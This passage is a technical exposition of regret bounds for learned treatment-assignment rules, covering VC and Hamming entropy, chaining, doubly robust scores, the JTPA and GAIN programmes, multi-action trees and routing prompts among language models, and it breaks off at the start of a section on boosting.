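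Kitagawa and Tetenov compute the intervals for the two learned rules by bootstrapping the whole class. They resample the applicants with replacement, re-estimate the gain of every rule, and record the largest change in either direction. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the half-width of the interval, and it estimates the uniform deviation that the theory bounds from above. For each resample, they search all linear rules exactly by solving a mixed-integer linear programme with one binary variable per applicant.

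The half-width is $816 for linear rules and $644 for treating everyone, so searching over every possible line widens the interval by only about a quarter. Regret is at most twice the uniform deviation, or about $1,630, which is more than the estimated gain. If the programme is free, a planner can conclude that the learned linear rule beats treating no one, since the interval lies above zero. But the rule's estimated advantage of $251 over treating everyone is well within the error.

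### Haussler's covering bound

Dudley's integral requires the covering numbers of the class. The VC dimension d is enough to bound them for any class of yes-or-no rules, including rules with two variables, where spacing thresholds evenly no longer works.

Suppose any two of D rules disagree on at least a share ε² of the sample, so that they lie at least ε apart. If we draw m cases at random, two given rules agree on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε²)^m ≤ exp(−mε²). If m = 2 log D / ε², the expected number of pairs that agree on every drawn case is below one, so some draw separates all D rules. The Sauer-Shelah lemma then gives D ≤ (em/d)^d. Because m contains log D, solving for D gives ε^(−2d) multiplied by an extra factor of order (log(1/ε))^d.

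In 1995 David Haussler removed this logarithm with an argument that needs fewer cases, because the draw no longer has to separate every pair of rules. When the cases are drawn one at a time, two rules that have agreed so far disagree on the next case with probability at least ε². So while many rules still share labellings, a new case tends to create pairs of labellings that differ only in that case. In a class of VC dimension d, the number of pairs of labellings that differ in a single case is at most d times the number of labellings, on any set of cases. The order of the draw is random, so the last of s cases accounts for only 1/s of these pairs on average. It follows that the s cases fail to separate, on average, at most a share 2d/(sε²) of the D rules.

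With s = (2d + 2)/ε² this share is d/(d + 1), so the class still produces at least D/(d + 1) different labellings. Applying the Sauer-Shelah lemma to them gives

N(ε) ≤ D(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε²)^d.

The formula does not depend on the sample size, and it depends on the number of variables only through d. For thresholds it gives about 30/ε², roughly 60 times the true covering number, but the integral uses only the square root of the logarithm of this bound. Textbook versions often leave the constant unspecified. For example, Gu (2021), *Vapnik-Červonenkis (VC) Classes and Uniform Entropy*, gives a version that holds for every probability distribution, with an unspecified universal constant K.

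### From the covering bound to the regret bound

Haussler's bound implies log N(ε) ≤ d(3.39 + 2 log(1/ε)) for every d ≥ 1. The square root of the bracket has integral 2.29 between 0 and 1, so Dudley's bound becomes

R_n⁺ ≤ 27.5 √(d/n).

This is the complexity of the rules themselves, coded 1 for a place and 0 for none. Estimated gains also depend on the outcomes. Case i contributes gᵢ to a rule's estimated gain if the rule treats it, and zero otherwise. Here gᵢ is the outcome divided by the propensity of the action taken, with a minus sign for people who were not eligible. If outcomes lie between −M/2 and M/2 and propensities are at least κ, no gᵢ exceeds M/(2κ) in absolute value.

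The expected largest signed average is a convex function of each gᵢ, so it is greatest when every gᵢ is at one of its two extremes. The random signs make the two extremes equivalent. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most M/(2κ) times that of the rules. Expected regret is at most twice the complexity of the scores, so

expected regret ≤ (M/κ) R_n⁺ ≤ 27.5 (M/κ) √(d/n).

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove a bound of the same form, C₁(M/κ)√(d/n), for known propensities. It holds for every population that satisfies the conditions on outcomes and overlap, even if the class doesn't contain the best possible rule. Their proof also uses chaining, but with absolute values and a covering bound for functions, which includes an unspecified constant K. If K were 1, C₁ would be about 78.

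Under this bound, a class with four times the VC dimension needs four times as many cases for the same guarantee. If the smallest propensity falls from one half to one tenth, the bound grows fivefold, and the planner needs 25 times as many cases to offset this. Kitagawa and Tetenov subtract the sample mean from the outcomes in the JTPA data, which replaces 1/κ by 2/κ + 1 in their proof and raises the factor from 3 to 7 when κ is one third.

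If the office can treat only a share q of the population and hands out places by lottery when a rule selects too many people, the factor 1/κ in the regret bound becomes 1/κ + 1/q. With 1/κ = 3 and places for one person in ten, the factor rises to 13.

### What a planner learns from the numbers

For linear rules on two variables and 9,000 applicants, Dudley's integral with Haussler's bound is 3.60, which, with the constant 12, gives a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.45. The Sauer-Shelah lemma allows about 1.2 × 10¹¹ labellings, and a union bound over them lowers the limit to 0.075. Straight lines can split 9,000 points in at most 80,991,002 ways, and using this smaller count lowers it further to 0.064.

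The table converts these numbers into regret for two outcomes, employment and earnings in dollars, using κ = 1/3 as in the JTPA lottery. For earnings, it sets the range M to $155,760, a recorded value that *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) cites from the JTPA data.

| Method | Bound on the complexity of the rules | Bound on expected regret, in work or not | Bound on expected regret, earnings |
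|---|---|---|---|
| Dudley's integral with constant 12 | 0.45 | 136 percentage points | $213,000 |
| Union bound, Sauer-Shelah count | 0.075 | 23 percentage points | $35,000 |
| Union bound, exact count of splits | 0.064 | 19 percentage points | $30,000 |

Dudley's bound is uninformative for both outcomes because it is no smaller than the largest possible loss, which is 100 percentage points for employment and the full range for earnings. The union bound is informative for employment. Averaged over repeated trials, the learned rule loses at most 23 percentage points of employment compared with the best linear rule. This would rule out a disaster, but 23 points is still a large loss when a training programme that raised employment by five points would be a success. For earnings, the union bound is about 25 times the estimated gain, and lowering it to $500 would take about 93 million applicants.

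As with thresholds, Dudley's bound has the better rate but a large constant, so here it is smaller than the union bound only beyond about 10¹³⁵ applicants. Summing the chaining links level by level instead of using the integral lowers the bound from 0.45 to 0.24.

The bootstrap bound on regret was about $1,630, so even the union bound is more than 20 times too large. Much of the excess comes from M/κ. The interval for treating everyone implies that the gᵢ have a standard deviation of about $35,000, while the union bound allows each of them to be as large as $234,000. The rest comes largely from counting millions of nearly identical rules separately. A planner who already has data should therefore use the bootstrap for the guarantee, although its validity rests on large-sample theory. The formula is useful for deciding how much the sample must grow if the class does.

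### Why no method can improve the rate for every population

A better proof could reduce the constant in the bound, but not the factor √(d/n). Kitagawa and Tetenov show that this factor is unavoidable by constructing populations on which every learning method must do badly.

The construction uses d types of applicant that the class shatters, each making up an equal share of the population. Without training, everyone earns the middle of the range. With training, a person earns either the top or the bottom of the range, and the chance of the top is ½ + γ for some types and ½ − γ for the others. The average effect of training is +γM for the first group and −γM for the second. There are 2^d ways to divide the types into those that gain and those that lose, and because the class shatters the types, it contains the best rule for each division.

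Now suppose we pick one of these divisions at random and assign the training by a fair lottery. About n/(2d) treated cases are informative about each type. If γ is of the order of √(d/n), the difference between winners and losers is about as large as the sampling error in n/(2d) cases. Any method then misjudges each type with a probability that does not fall as n grows. Each misjudged type adds γM/d to the regret, so the total over the d types is of order M√(d/n). Since this is the average regret over the 2^d populations, at least one of them must have regret this large.

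With γ = √(d/n), the calculation in Kitagawa and Tetenov gives a lower bound of ½ exp(−2√2) M√(d/n), or about 0.03 M√(d/n), for n ≥ 16d. For three types, 9,000 applicants and the JTPA earnings range, this is $84. A more careful choice of γ and a normal approximation raise it to about $340. With that γ, the average effects in the population are plus or minus $1,500, which is close to the estimated effect of the JTPA programme. But the earnings are unrealistic, since every trained person earns either nothing or $155,760.

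The lower bound applies to every method, including regression and methods that choose rules outside the class. It does not contain κ, so it leaves open whether regret must grow as fast as 1/κ. With κ = 1/3, the upper bound with the constant 27.5 is nearly 700 times the improved lower bound.

The construction also shows why an office has to restrict its class of rules. If every rule is allowed and a variable such as income is continuous, the class shatters sets of any size. One can then set d = n/16 for each sample size n, and the lower bound stays at about 0.7 per cent of M as n grows. *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) presents Jörg Stoye's corresponding 2009 result that, with a continuous variable and unrestricted rules, the worst-case regret of the best possible method does not decrease with the sample size.

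### Faster rates when few people are near zero effect

In the hard populations, the effect of training is close to zero for every type, and it gets closer as the sample grows. In most real populations, the effect does not depend on the sample size, and many applicants are far from the point where the best decision changes.

The margin condition makes this precise. Write τ(x) for the average effect on people with characteristics x. The condition requires numbers η > 0 and α > 0 such that, for all t between 0 and η,

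P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/η)^α.

A large α means that very few people have an effect near zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that if the class also contains the best possible rule, which treats exactly the people with τ(x) ≥ 0, then expected regret is at most a constant times (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). They also prove that no method has a faster rate for all populations that satisfy these conditions.

| How the effect varies across people | α | Regret bound shrinks like | Cases needed to halve the bound |
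|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | none | (d/n)^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Flattens out like a cubic curve where it crosses zero | 1/3 | (d/n)^(4/7) | 3.4 times as many |
| Crosses zero at a steady slope | 1 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 2.8 times as many |
| Jumps across zero, with nobody near it | any | close to d/n | about twice as many |

The proof localises the chaining argument by applying it only to rules near the best one. Its first step shows that a rule with low regret must agree with the best rule about most people. A rule loses |τ(x)| for each person whom it treats differently from the best rule. At most a share (t/η)^α of the population has |τ(x)| < t, so if the rule disagrees with the best rule on a share p of the population, its regret r is at least t(p − (t/η)^α). Maximising this bound over t shows that p is at most a constant times r^(α/(1+α)).

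The bound on the errors is tighter for rules close to the best one. Rules that disagree with the best one on at most a share p of the population lie within distance √p of it. Their chain starts at radius √p instead of 1, so the errors are at most of order √p · √(d/n). For linear rules and 9,000 applicants, Dudley's bound on the complexity falls from 0.45 to 0.18 if the rules disagree with the best one on at most a tenth of the sample, and to 0.07 if they disagree on at most a hundredth.

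The regret r of the learned rule is at most of order √p · √(d/n), and p is in turn at most of order r^(α/(1+α)). Solving for r gives a bound of order (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). A bound over the whole class doesn't give this rate because it includes the errors of rules that the data would quickly rule out, such as treating no one when nine tenths of the applicants benefit.

Even without a margin condition, regret falls faster than 1/√n for any fixed population if the class of rules has finite VC dimension and contains its own limits. The learned rule gets ever closer to the set of best rules as n grows, and its regret is at most the difference between its estimation error and that of the nearest best rule. Chaining over pairs of rules at a shrinking distance shows that this difference shrinks at that faster rate. This is consistent with the lower bound, which uses a different population for each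 n.

A planner can rarely use the faster rates as a guarantee. The constant depends on η and α, which describe the unknown effects, and a class chosen for its simplicity may not contain the best conceivable rule. The condition also fails if training has exactly zero effect on a whole group, a case that evaluators often want to test. Prior knowledge can occasionally justify the condition, for instance when the effect is known to fall steadily with prior earnings. Tetenov regards the results as mainly of theoretical value because they do not change how anyone computes the rule. They also explain why simulated regret often falls faster than 1/√n.

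### The VC assumption in work from 2026

Finite VC dimension remains the standard assumption, as in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* and Ye's (2026) *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*. Ye replaces the single estimate of each rule's gain with a distribution of possible gains, by giving the applicants random weights, finding the best rule for the reweighted data, and repeating this many times. For classes of finite VC dimension, Ye proves that regret falls at the same optimal rate as in Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound. The theorem requires the outcome to have a finite moment of order slightly above two, but the outcome need not be bounded. This is an advantage for earnings, since the largest value in the data determined M in the dollar figures above.

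Ye also applies the method to the 9,223 JTPA applicants. The estimated gain of the best linear rule lies at about the 31st percentile of the distribution of maximum gains across reweighted data sets, and that of the best decision tree with two levels of questions at about the 23rd. Ye takes this as a sign that the usual estimates may understate what the best rule can achieve. A simpler explanation is the upward bias from choosing a rule and estimating its gain on the same data. The best rule is chosen again on each reweighted data set, so the average of the maxima can never be lower than the maximum on the original data, which is itself too high on average.

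The same effect makes the classes harder to compare. The best tree had a higher gain than the best linear rule in 94.8 per cent of the reweighted data sets. But trees with two levels can label four applicants in every possible way, whereas linear rules on two variables can do so for at most three. Trees are therefore better able to fit the random weights, and part of their lead may be noise.

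## Decision trees learned from observational data, with two or more actions

In the JTPA trial, a lottery fixed the propensities. In most other records, caseworkers, doctors or sales staff chose the actions, so an analyst must estimate the propensities from the same data used to select the rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov's method still works, but its regret then depends on the convergence rate of the propensity estimates, which is usually slower than 1/√n. Athey and Wager's *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021) recovers the rate √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d by using scores that are less sensitive to estimation errors. Its bound also depends on the standard deviation of the scores, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's depends on the largest possible score.

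### Doubly robust scores and cross-fitting

Write m(x,1) and m(x,0) for the average outcome with and without treatment among people with characteristics x, and e(x) for the propensity of treatment. The analyst estimates these functions with any regression method and marks the estimates with a hat. If Wᵢ is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, the doubly robust score of case i is

Γ̂ᵢ = m̂(Xᵢ,1) − m̂(Xᵢ,0) + (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / [ê(Xᵢ)(1 − ê(Xᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ,Wᵢ)).

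The first two terms are the predicted effect of treatment. The last term corrects this prediction. It is the error in the person's predicted outcome, divided by the propensity of the action taken, with a minus sign if the person was untreated.

Suppose the model predicts earnings, in thousands of dollars, of 14 with a training place and 12 without one, and the propensity of getting a place is 2/3. A person who got a place and earned 17 has a score of 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 6.5. A person who did not get a place and earned 9 has a score of 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. The inverse-propensity scores of these two people would be 25.5 and −27, so the doubly robust scores are far less noisy.

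The name refers to what happens when the estimates are wrong. For treated outcomes, the bias of the score is

(m̂(x,1) − m(x,1)) · (ê(x) − e(x)) / ê(x),

the product of the two errors divided by the estimated propensity. If either estimate is correct, the bias is zero. If the true propensity is 0.5 and the estimate 0.6, while the prediction is 16 instead of 14, the bias is 0.33. Inverse-propensity weighting with the same wrong propensity would be off by 2.33.

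Cross-fitting keeps a person's own outcome out of that person's predictions. The analyst divides the data into folds, for example ten, and scores each fold with models trained on the other nine. Without this step, a flexible model could fit the noise in a person's outcome, which would make the correction term too small and correlate the model's errors with the score's errors.

The learned rule is the rule π in the class with the largest average of (2π(Xᵢ) − 1)Γ̂ᵢ. The scores Γ̂ᵢ count positively for people the rule treats and negatively for those it doesn't. The average estimates A(π), the rule's gain over its opposite, which is twice its gain over assigning treatment by a fair coin toss.

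### A distance weighted by the scores

The regret bounds for the JTPA rules multiplied the complexity of the class by the largest possible score, although hardly anyone has a score that large. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"*, avoid this by building the scores into the distance between rules. For a sample with scores Γ₁, …, Γₙ they define

D²(π, π′) = Σ Γᵢ² (π(Xᵢ) − π′(Xᵢ))² / Σ Γᵢ².

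This is the share of the total squared score that comes from people on whom the two rules disagree. Two rules can therefore be farther apart if they disagree about one person with a very large score than if they disagree about a hundred people with tiny scores.

Chaining needs covering numbers for this distance, which changes from sample to sample because it depends on the outcomes. Athey and Wager remove the weights by copying each case in proportion to its squared score. Suppose three people have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The enlarged sample has one copy of the first person, four of the second and nine of the third, so two rules that disagree only about the third person disagree on 9 of 14 cases. Their squared distance D² in the original sample is also 9/14. If the squared scores are not whole numbers, a large enough enlarged sample approximates the weights as closely as needed.

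The Hamming distance between two rules is the share of cases on which they disagree. The Hamming covering number N_H(ε) is the number of rules needed for a cover at Hamming distance ε in the worst case over finite samples of every size, and its logarithm is the Hamming entropy. Since these samples include the enlarged sample, a cover in the weighted distance D at radius ε needs at most N_H(ε²) rules. The radius is squared because D is the square root of a share.

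Dudley's argument now applies with almost no change. On a fixed sample, the signed averages of Γᵢπ(Xᵢ) for two rules differ by a sum of weighted coin flips, and Massart's lemma bounds it through D and the root-mean-square score. If S is the mean squared score in the population, then

R_n⁺ ≤ 12 √(S/n) κ(Π), where κ(Π) = ∫₀¹ √(log N_H(ε²)) dε.

The notation κ(Π) for this entropy integral comes from *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) and is unrelated to the overlap constant κ. If the scores use the true propensities, expected regret is at most twice the complexity, or 24 κ(Π)√(S/n), for any sample size. Haussler's bound gives κ(Π) ≤ 2.29√d, so expected regret is at most 55√(dS/n).

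In the JTPA data, the standard deviation of the scores is about 15 per cent of the largest possible score. The table shows how this changes the earlier regret bounds for linear rules with 9,000 applicants. Massart's lemma also uses the root-mean-square score, so the union bound improves by the same factor.

| Method | Regret bound with the largest score | Regret bound with the standard deviation |
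|---|---|---|
| Dudley's integral with constant 12 | $213,000 | $32,000 |
| Union bound, Sauer-Shelah count | $35,000 | $5,300 |
| Union bound, exact count of splits | $30,000 | $4,500 |

The best of these bounds is now less than three times the bootstrap figure of $1,630, and about three times the estimated gain. To get a guarantee at a stated confidence level, Athey and Wager replace McDiarmid's inequality with Talagrand's, which also depends on the variance. In the JTPA example, this lowers the term for 95 per cent confidence from about $6,000 to $900, though this holds only for large samples.

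Athey and Wager's own proof bounds the links with Bernstein's inequality, which contains an extra term for the largest score. That term weakens the bound when links are short, so they use one link per level down to a certain depth, then cross many levels in a single jump. For n = 19,170 cases and a class whose VC dimension is at most n^0.2, or about 7, the single links stop at level 4 and the jump ends at level 11. They bound the remainder with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

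When the chain starts at radius 1/2, the constant in front of √(dS/n) is 52, of which 41 comes from the links. When it starts at radius 1/512, the constant falls to 20, with about 19 from a union bound over a very fine cover and at most 1 from the links. As with the threshold rules, the coarse levels of the chain add the most to the constant.

### Slicing the class by regret

The factor 2π(x) − 1 is always 1 or −1, so every rule's scores have the same mean square S. The variance of a rule's scores is therefore S − A(π)², and better rules have a smaller variance. Athey and Wager use this by applying the bound only to a slice of the class, the rules with regret of at most λ. The variance in this slice is at most S* + 4λA*, where S* is the smallest variance in the class and A* is the largest value of A(π).

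The proof first bounds the errors over the whole class. This shows that, with probability approaching 1, every rule with a nearly maximal estimate has regret below a small fixed λ. The bound for that slice then applies to the learned rule. To get the smaller variance into the bound, the proof subtracts A* from every score inside the signed average. The subtraction changes nothing in expectation, since the same signed constant appears for every rule. The result is that, for large n,

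expected regret ≤ 60 √(d S*/n).

If S is at least four times S*, the bound also includes a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Athey and Wager's lower bound has the same form with 0.33 in place of 60, so for two actions the constant 60 is less than 200 times too large.

Slicing makes little difference when treatment effects are small compared with the noise. For the best linear rule in the JTPA data, A is about $1,660 and the standard deviation of the scores is $35,000, so S* is only about 0.2 per cent below S. Slicing by regret changes only the constant, unlike localisation under the margin condition, which changes the rate.

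### Why estimating the scores costs so little

The bound so far concerns scores with the true functions m and e. With estimated functions, each rule's average score changes by three amounts:

- the errors in the estimated weights, multiplied by the random noise in the outcomes
- the errors in the predicted outcomes, including the correction that the true weights apply to them
- the product of the errors in the weights and the errors in the predictions

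With cross-fitting, each model is fitted without the cases it scores, so the noise terms and the corrected prediction errors average to zero for each rule. Both are therefore estimation errors with small scores, and the same chaining argument bounds them over the whole class. If the models have a root-mean-square error of order n^(−1/4), these terms are of order n^(−1/4)√(d/n). For 19,170 cases, n^(−1/4) is about 0.085, so they are small compared with the main term √(d/n).

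The product of the errors does not average to zero. By Cauchy-Schwarz, it is at most the product of the two root-mean-square errors. This bound is the same for every rule because 2π(x) − 1 is always 1 or −1, so searching a large class does not increase it. Athey and Wager assume that the product shrinks faster than 1/√n. Both models can then converge quite slowly, and a very accurate propensity model can make up for a poor outcome model.

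Inverse-propensity weighting lacks this protection, because errors in the propensities enter the estimate directly. According to Zhou and colleagues, if all models have errors of order n^(−1/4), the regret bound for inverse-propensity weighting is also of order n^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many cases, compared with 4 times for doubly robust scores.

These results describe large samples, and Athey and Wager give evidence that the theory can be inaccurate even with thousands of cases. Their method also covers small changes to a continuous treatment, such as a price, where the score requires the slope of the predicted outcome and the density of past prices. In simulations with 16,200 cases, the typical error of the estimated average effect was 2.5 times its standard error in an easier design and 5.3 times in a harder one, whereas the theory predicts a ratio of 1. The learned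 trees still improved steadily as the sample grew from 600 to 16,200 cases, with their value rising from 0.014 to 0.029 in the easier design and from 0.018 to 0.037 in the harder one.

### The Hamming entropy of a decision tree

A decision tree of depth 2 splits people by one condition, such as whether they finished high school, then splits each group by a second condition that can depend on the first result, and assigns an action to each of the four resulting groups. A tree of depth L has 2^L − 1 splits and 2^L leaves. Each split compares one of p covariates with a threshold, and each leaf assigns one of K actions.

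There are p^(2^L − 1) ways to choose the covariates and K^(2^L) ways to choose the actions, so only the thresholds need rounding. Suppose we round the threshold at each split so that at most a share ε/L of the cases that reach it switch sides. The splits at one level divide the cases among themselves, so at most a share ε/L of all cases goes astray at that level, and at most a share ε over all L levels. Since L/ε + 1 candidate thresholds per split are enough,

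log N_H(ε) ≤ (2^L − 1) [log p + log(L/ε + 1)] + 2^L log K.

For depth 2, ten covariates and two actions, this is 9.68 + 3 log(1 + 2/ε). At ε = 0.01 it is 25.6, which corresponds to a cover of 130 billion trees. The table compares depths for the same numbers of covariates and actions.

| Depth | Splits | Trees in a cover at 1% disagreement | Hamming entropy at 1% | κ(Π) is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
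| 1 | 1 | 4,040 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 25.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 61.6 | 6.6 |

The entropy integrals are modest even though the covers are huge. For comparison, Haussler's bound gives κ(Π) ≤ 7.6 for the class of linear rules on the same ten covariates, which has VC dimension 11. Raising the number of covariates from 10 to 100 increases κ(Π) for depth 2 only from 4.2 to 5.0.

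The rounding argument also helps with computation. Zhou and colleagues find the best tree exactly with either a mixed-integer programme or a specialised tree search, and speed up the search by trying only a limited number of thresholds per covariate. If rounding thresholds to a grid moves at most one per cent of people across any split, the best depth-2 tree on the grid can agree with the best tree overall on at least 98 per cent of people.

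### The California GAIN programme

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a Californian welfare-to-work programme that started in 1986 and offered education and help finding a job. Between 1988 and 1993, the Manpower Development Research Corporation ran a randomised study of it, in which some registrants could use the programme at once and others had to wait until 1993. Athey and Wager use 19,170 registrants from four counties and 28 covariates. The outcome is average quarterly income over the nine years after randomisation.

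Each county ran its own lottery. The share of people who could use GAIN ranged from 50 to 86 per cent across counties, and the average quarterly income of those who had to wait ranged from $640 to $1,040. Athey and Wager pooled the four trials and left out each person's county, which created an artificial observational study whose correct answer they could check.

The plain difference in average income was $208 a quarter (standard error $28). The doubly robust estimate was $141 (standard error $26), close to the $146 estimated using each county's true treatment share, so the 28 covariates removed nearly all of the bias from pooling. White registrants were more likely to be treated and had higher incomes without treatment, so the models needed race to correct the bias. The rule did not use race or other sensitive characteristics, which is possible because the method estimates the scores and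 selects the rule in separate steps.

Athey and Wager set the cost of treatment at $140 a quarter, close to the average effect, so that a rule could gain only by picking the right people. To remove the optimistic bias, they learned each rule on nine tenths of the data and evaluated it on the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten parts. The table shows the estimated improvement, measured by A(π), in dollars per quarter, with standard errors of about $26 in the first column and $28 in the second.

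| Method | Scores with estimated propensities | Scores with the counties' true propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone whose predicted effect exceeds the cost | $77 | $63 |
| Inverse-propensity scores, tree of depth 1 | $65 | $48 |
| Inverse-propensity scores, tree of depth 2 | $43 | $29 |
| Doubly robust scores, tree of depth 1 | $68 | $50 |
| Doubly robust scores, tree of depth 2 | $91 | $80 |

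The deeper tree did better with doubly robust scores and worse with inverse-propensity scores. We would expect this if a richer class mainly fits noise when the scores are noisy. But most of the differences are smaller than one standard error, so the ranking is uncertain. Since A(π) is twice the gain over assigning the programme by coin toss, the best tree gains about $45 a quarter over that baseline.

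The trees of depth 1 and 2 agree on the roughly 75% of registrants who received pay three quarters before the lottery, and the deeper tree uses a different rule for the others. According to *Policy Learning with α Expected Welfare*, a rule that maximises average income in this setting tends to favour high-school graduates with short spells of unemployment. It can overlook people with less education or longer unemployment who might also benefit substantially. Regret does not reflect this problem because it measures only the average.

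The theoretical bounds give much weaker assurance than cross-validation. The standard error of $26 implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about $3,600. For trees of depth 2 on at most 28 covariates, κ(Π) is at most 4.6, and the chaining bound on regret is about $2,850 a quarter, several times the average income of the people concerned. A union bound over all labellings gives $480, which is still more than five times the estimated improvement of the best tree and leaves out the error from estimating the scores.

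### More than two actions

Many decisions have more than two options. An employment office may choose among a training course, help with job search and a wage subsidy. Rules for two actions rely on coding them as 1 and −1 and on a single score for the effect of one over the other, and neither idea extends directly to K actions. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each case a vector with one score per action:

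Γ̂ᵢ(a) = μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = a} · (Yᵢ − μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ)) / êₐ(Xᵢ).

Here Aᵢ is the recorded action, μ̂ₐ(x) the predicted outcome under action a, and êₐ(x) the estimated propensity of that action. Suppose a model predicts earnings of 14, 12 and 13 under the three programmes. A person took the second, whose propensity was 1/4, and earned 15. Only the entry for the recorded action receives a correction, (15 − 12)/(1/4) = 12, so the vector is (14, 24, 13). A rule's estimated value is the average, over all cases, of the entry for the action that the rule selects.

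Zhou and colleagues prove that this method, with cross-fitting, has regret of order 1/√n under the same condition on the product of the errors. Earlier regret bounds for more than two actions shrank more slowly as n grew.

The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to several actions. A policy class shatters a set of people in Natarajan's sense if there are two rules that disagree about every person in the set and, for every subset, some policy in the class matches the first rule on that subset and the second on the rest of the set. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest such set. With two actions it equals the VC dimension.

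A policy class has a finite Natarajan dimension exactly when its entropy integral κ(Π) is finite. If a class shatters D people, there are two rules that disagree on all of them, and the class produces all 2^D combinations of the two. One rule can lie within a Hamming distance of 0.1 of at most 2^(0.47D) of these combinations, so a cover at that distance needs at least 2^(0.53D) rules, and κ(Π) is at least 0.19√D. Conversely, by Natarajan's lemma, a class of dimension D can label m people in at most m^D K^(2D) ways. The random-draw argument that preceded Haussler's bound then shows that κ(Π) is at most of order √(D log(DK)). For trees, the direct count above is simpler and gives explicit numbers.

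The chaining argument carries over if the range of a case's score vector, its largest entry minus its smallest, takes the place of the single score. Where two rules agree, their scores are identical, and where they disagree, their scores differ by at most this range. Copying cases in proportion to the squared range leads back to Hamming distance. If W is the mean squared range, then for scores with the true propensities

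expected regret ≤ 24 κ(Π) √(W/n).

With two actions, the range is the absolute value of the doubly robust score, so W equals S and the formula does not change.

Suppose a lottery assigns 10,000 applicants to three programmes with equal probability, and every applicant has probability one half of being in work a year later. If the model predicts one half throughout, the correction for the recorded action is 3 × (±0.5), so every range is 1.5 and W is 2.25. For trees of depth 2 on ten covariates, κ(Π) is at most 4.4. The chaining bound on regret is then 159 percentage points, which is useless, while a union bound over all labellings gives 26 points. To guarantee a regret of at most 5 points, the union bound requires about 360,000 applicants and the chaining bound about 10 million.

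The number of actions affects the bound mainly through the scores. Going from 2 to 20 actions raises κ(Π) for these trees only from 4.2 to 5.2, because the actions in the leaves contribute 4 log K to the entropy. But if all actions are equally likely, each now has a propensity of 1/20, and the range of the score vector grows from 1 to 10. The resulting bound is somewhat pessimistic, because two rules receive different scores only for people whose recorded action is one that either rule would choose, about one person in ten. Starting the chain at the correspondingly smaller radius cuts the bound by roughly two thirds.

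### Choosing a language model for each prompt

The same problem arises when a company has several language models and wants to send each prompt to the one that will answer it best. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, treat the prompt as the covariates and the models as the actions. In each of T rounds, two models answer the same prompt and a human or an AI judge picks the better answer, so the data contain comparisons instead of numerical outcomes.

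The Bradley-Terry-Luce model turns such comparisons into values. Each model a has a latent score θᵃ(x) on prompt x and beats model b with probability σ(θᵃ(x) − θᵇ(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so Roy and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. A model that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons. The value of a routing rule is the average latent score of the model it selects, and its regret is how far that value falls short of the best rule's in the class.

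Real preferences may not fit this model. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time, no latent scores can reproduce the cycle. Roy and colleagues then define the target as the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the cycle, all three models receive the same score by symmetry, so any choice among them has zero regret.

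Because a fitted model of the latent scores will have errors, Roy and colleagues add a first-order correction, which plays the role of the correction term in a doubly robust score. With only two models, where p̂ is the predicted chance that the first wins and θ̂ its predicted lead, such a corrected score is

θ̂ + (Y − p̂) / [p̂(1 − p̂)],

where Y is 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses. At a predicted lead of 1, a win gives a score of 2.4 and a loss a score of −2.7, and if the prediction is right these average to 1. The variance of the score is 1/[p(1 − p)] for a true win rate of p, which is 4 for evenly matched models and about 100 if one of them wins 99 per cent of the time. A comparison between two very unequal models therefore says little about the exact size of the lead.

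A rule that routes each prompt to one of several models is a multi-action policy, so κ(Π) also measures the complexity of a class of such rules. For trees of depth 2 on ten features of the prompt, κ(Π) is at most 4.2 with two models and 5.2 with twenty. With two evenly matched models and 10,000 independent comparisons, the chaining bound on regret is 2.0 in units of the latent score, and the union bound is 0.35. A model with a lead of 0.35 wins 59 per cent of its comparisons.

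Comparisons cost money, and twenty models give 190 possible pairs. Roy and colleagues therefore choose each round's pair based on how uncertain the current estimates are, rather than at random. They prove that the regret has the best possible rate, and that the latent-score estimates need only the moderate accuracy that doubly robust methods require. In simulations and on three benchmark datasets of language-model comparisons, their method identified the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. Because adaptive selection makes each round depend on earlier ones, the symmetrisation argument for independent cases does not apply directly. The covering numbers of the routing class stay the same, because they do not depend on how the data were collected.

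## Weighted votes of simple rules, and the size of their convex hull

Shallow decision trees are easy to read but can express only simple patterns. Boosting combines many simple rules. It adds one small tree at a time, choosing each to correct the errors of the sum so far. The final rule treats everyone whose weighted sum is positive. *Boosting Algorithms for Estimating Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) builds treatment rules this way with XGBoost, a popular program for boosting trees. Random forests also combine trees, but they weight them equally and don't fit each tree to correct earlier errors.

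A boosted rule may contain hundreds of trees and thousands of splits, so a bound that grows with the number of splits would soon be useless. Some bounds for weighted averages do not depend on how many rules are averaged. Whether they apply depends on how the office turns the average into a decision.

### Using the average as a lottery

Start with a base class of simple yes-or-no rules, coded 1 for a place and 0 for none. Its convex hull is the set of all weighted averages

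f(x) = λ₁h₁(x) + λ₂h₂(x) + … + λ_T h_T(x),

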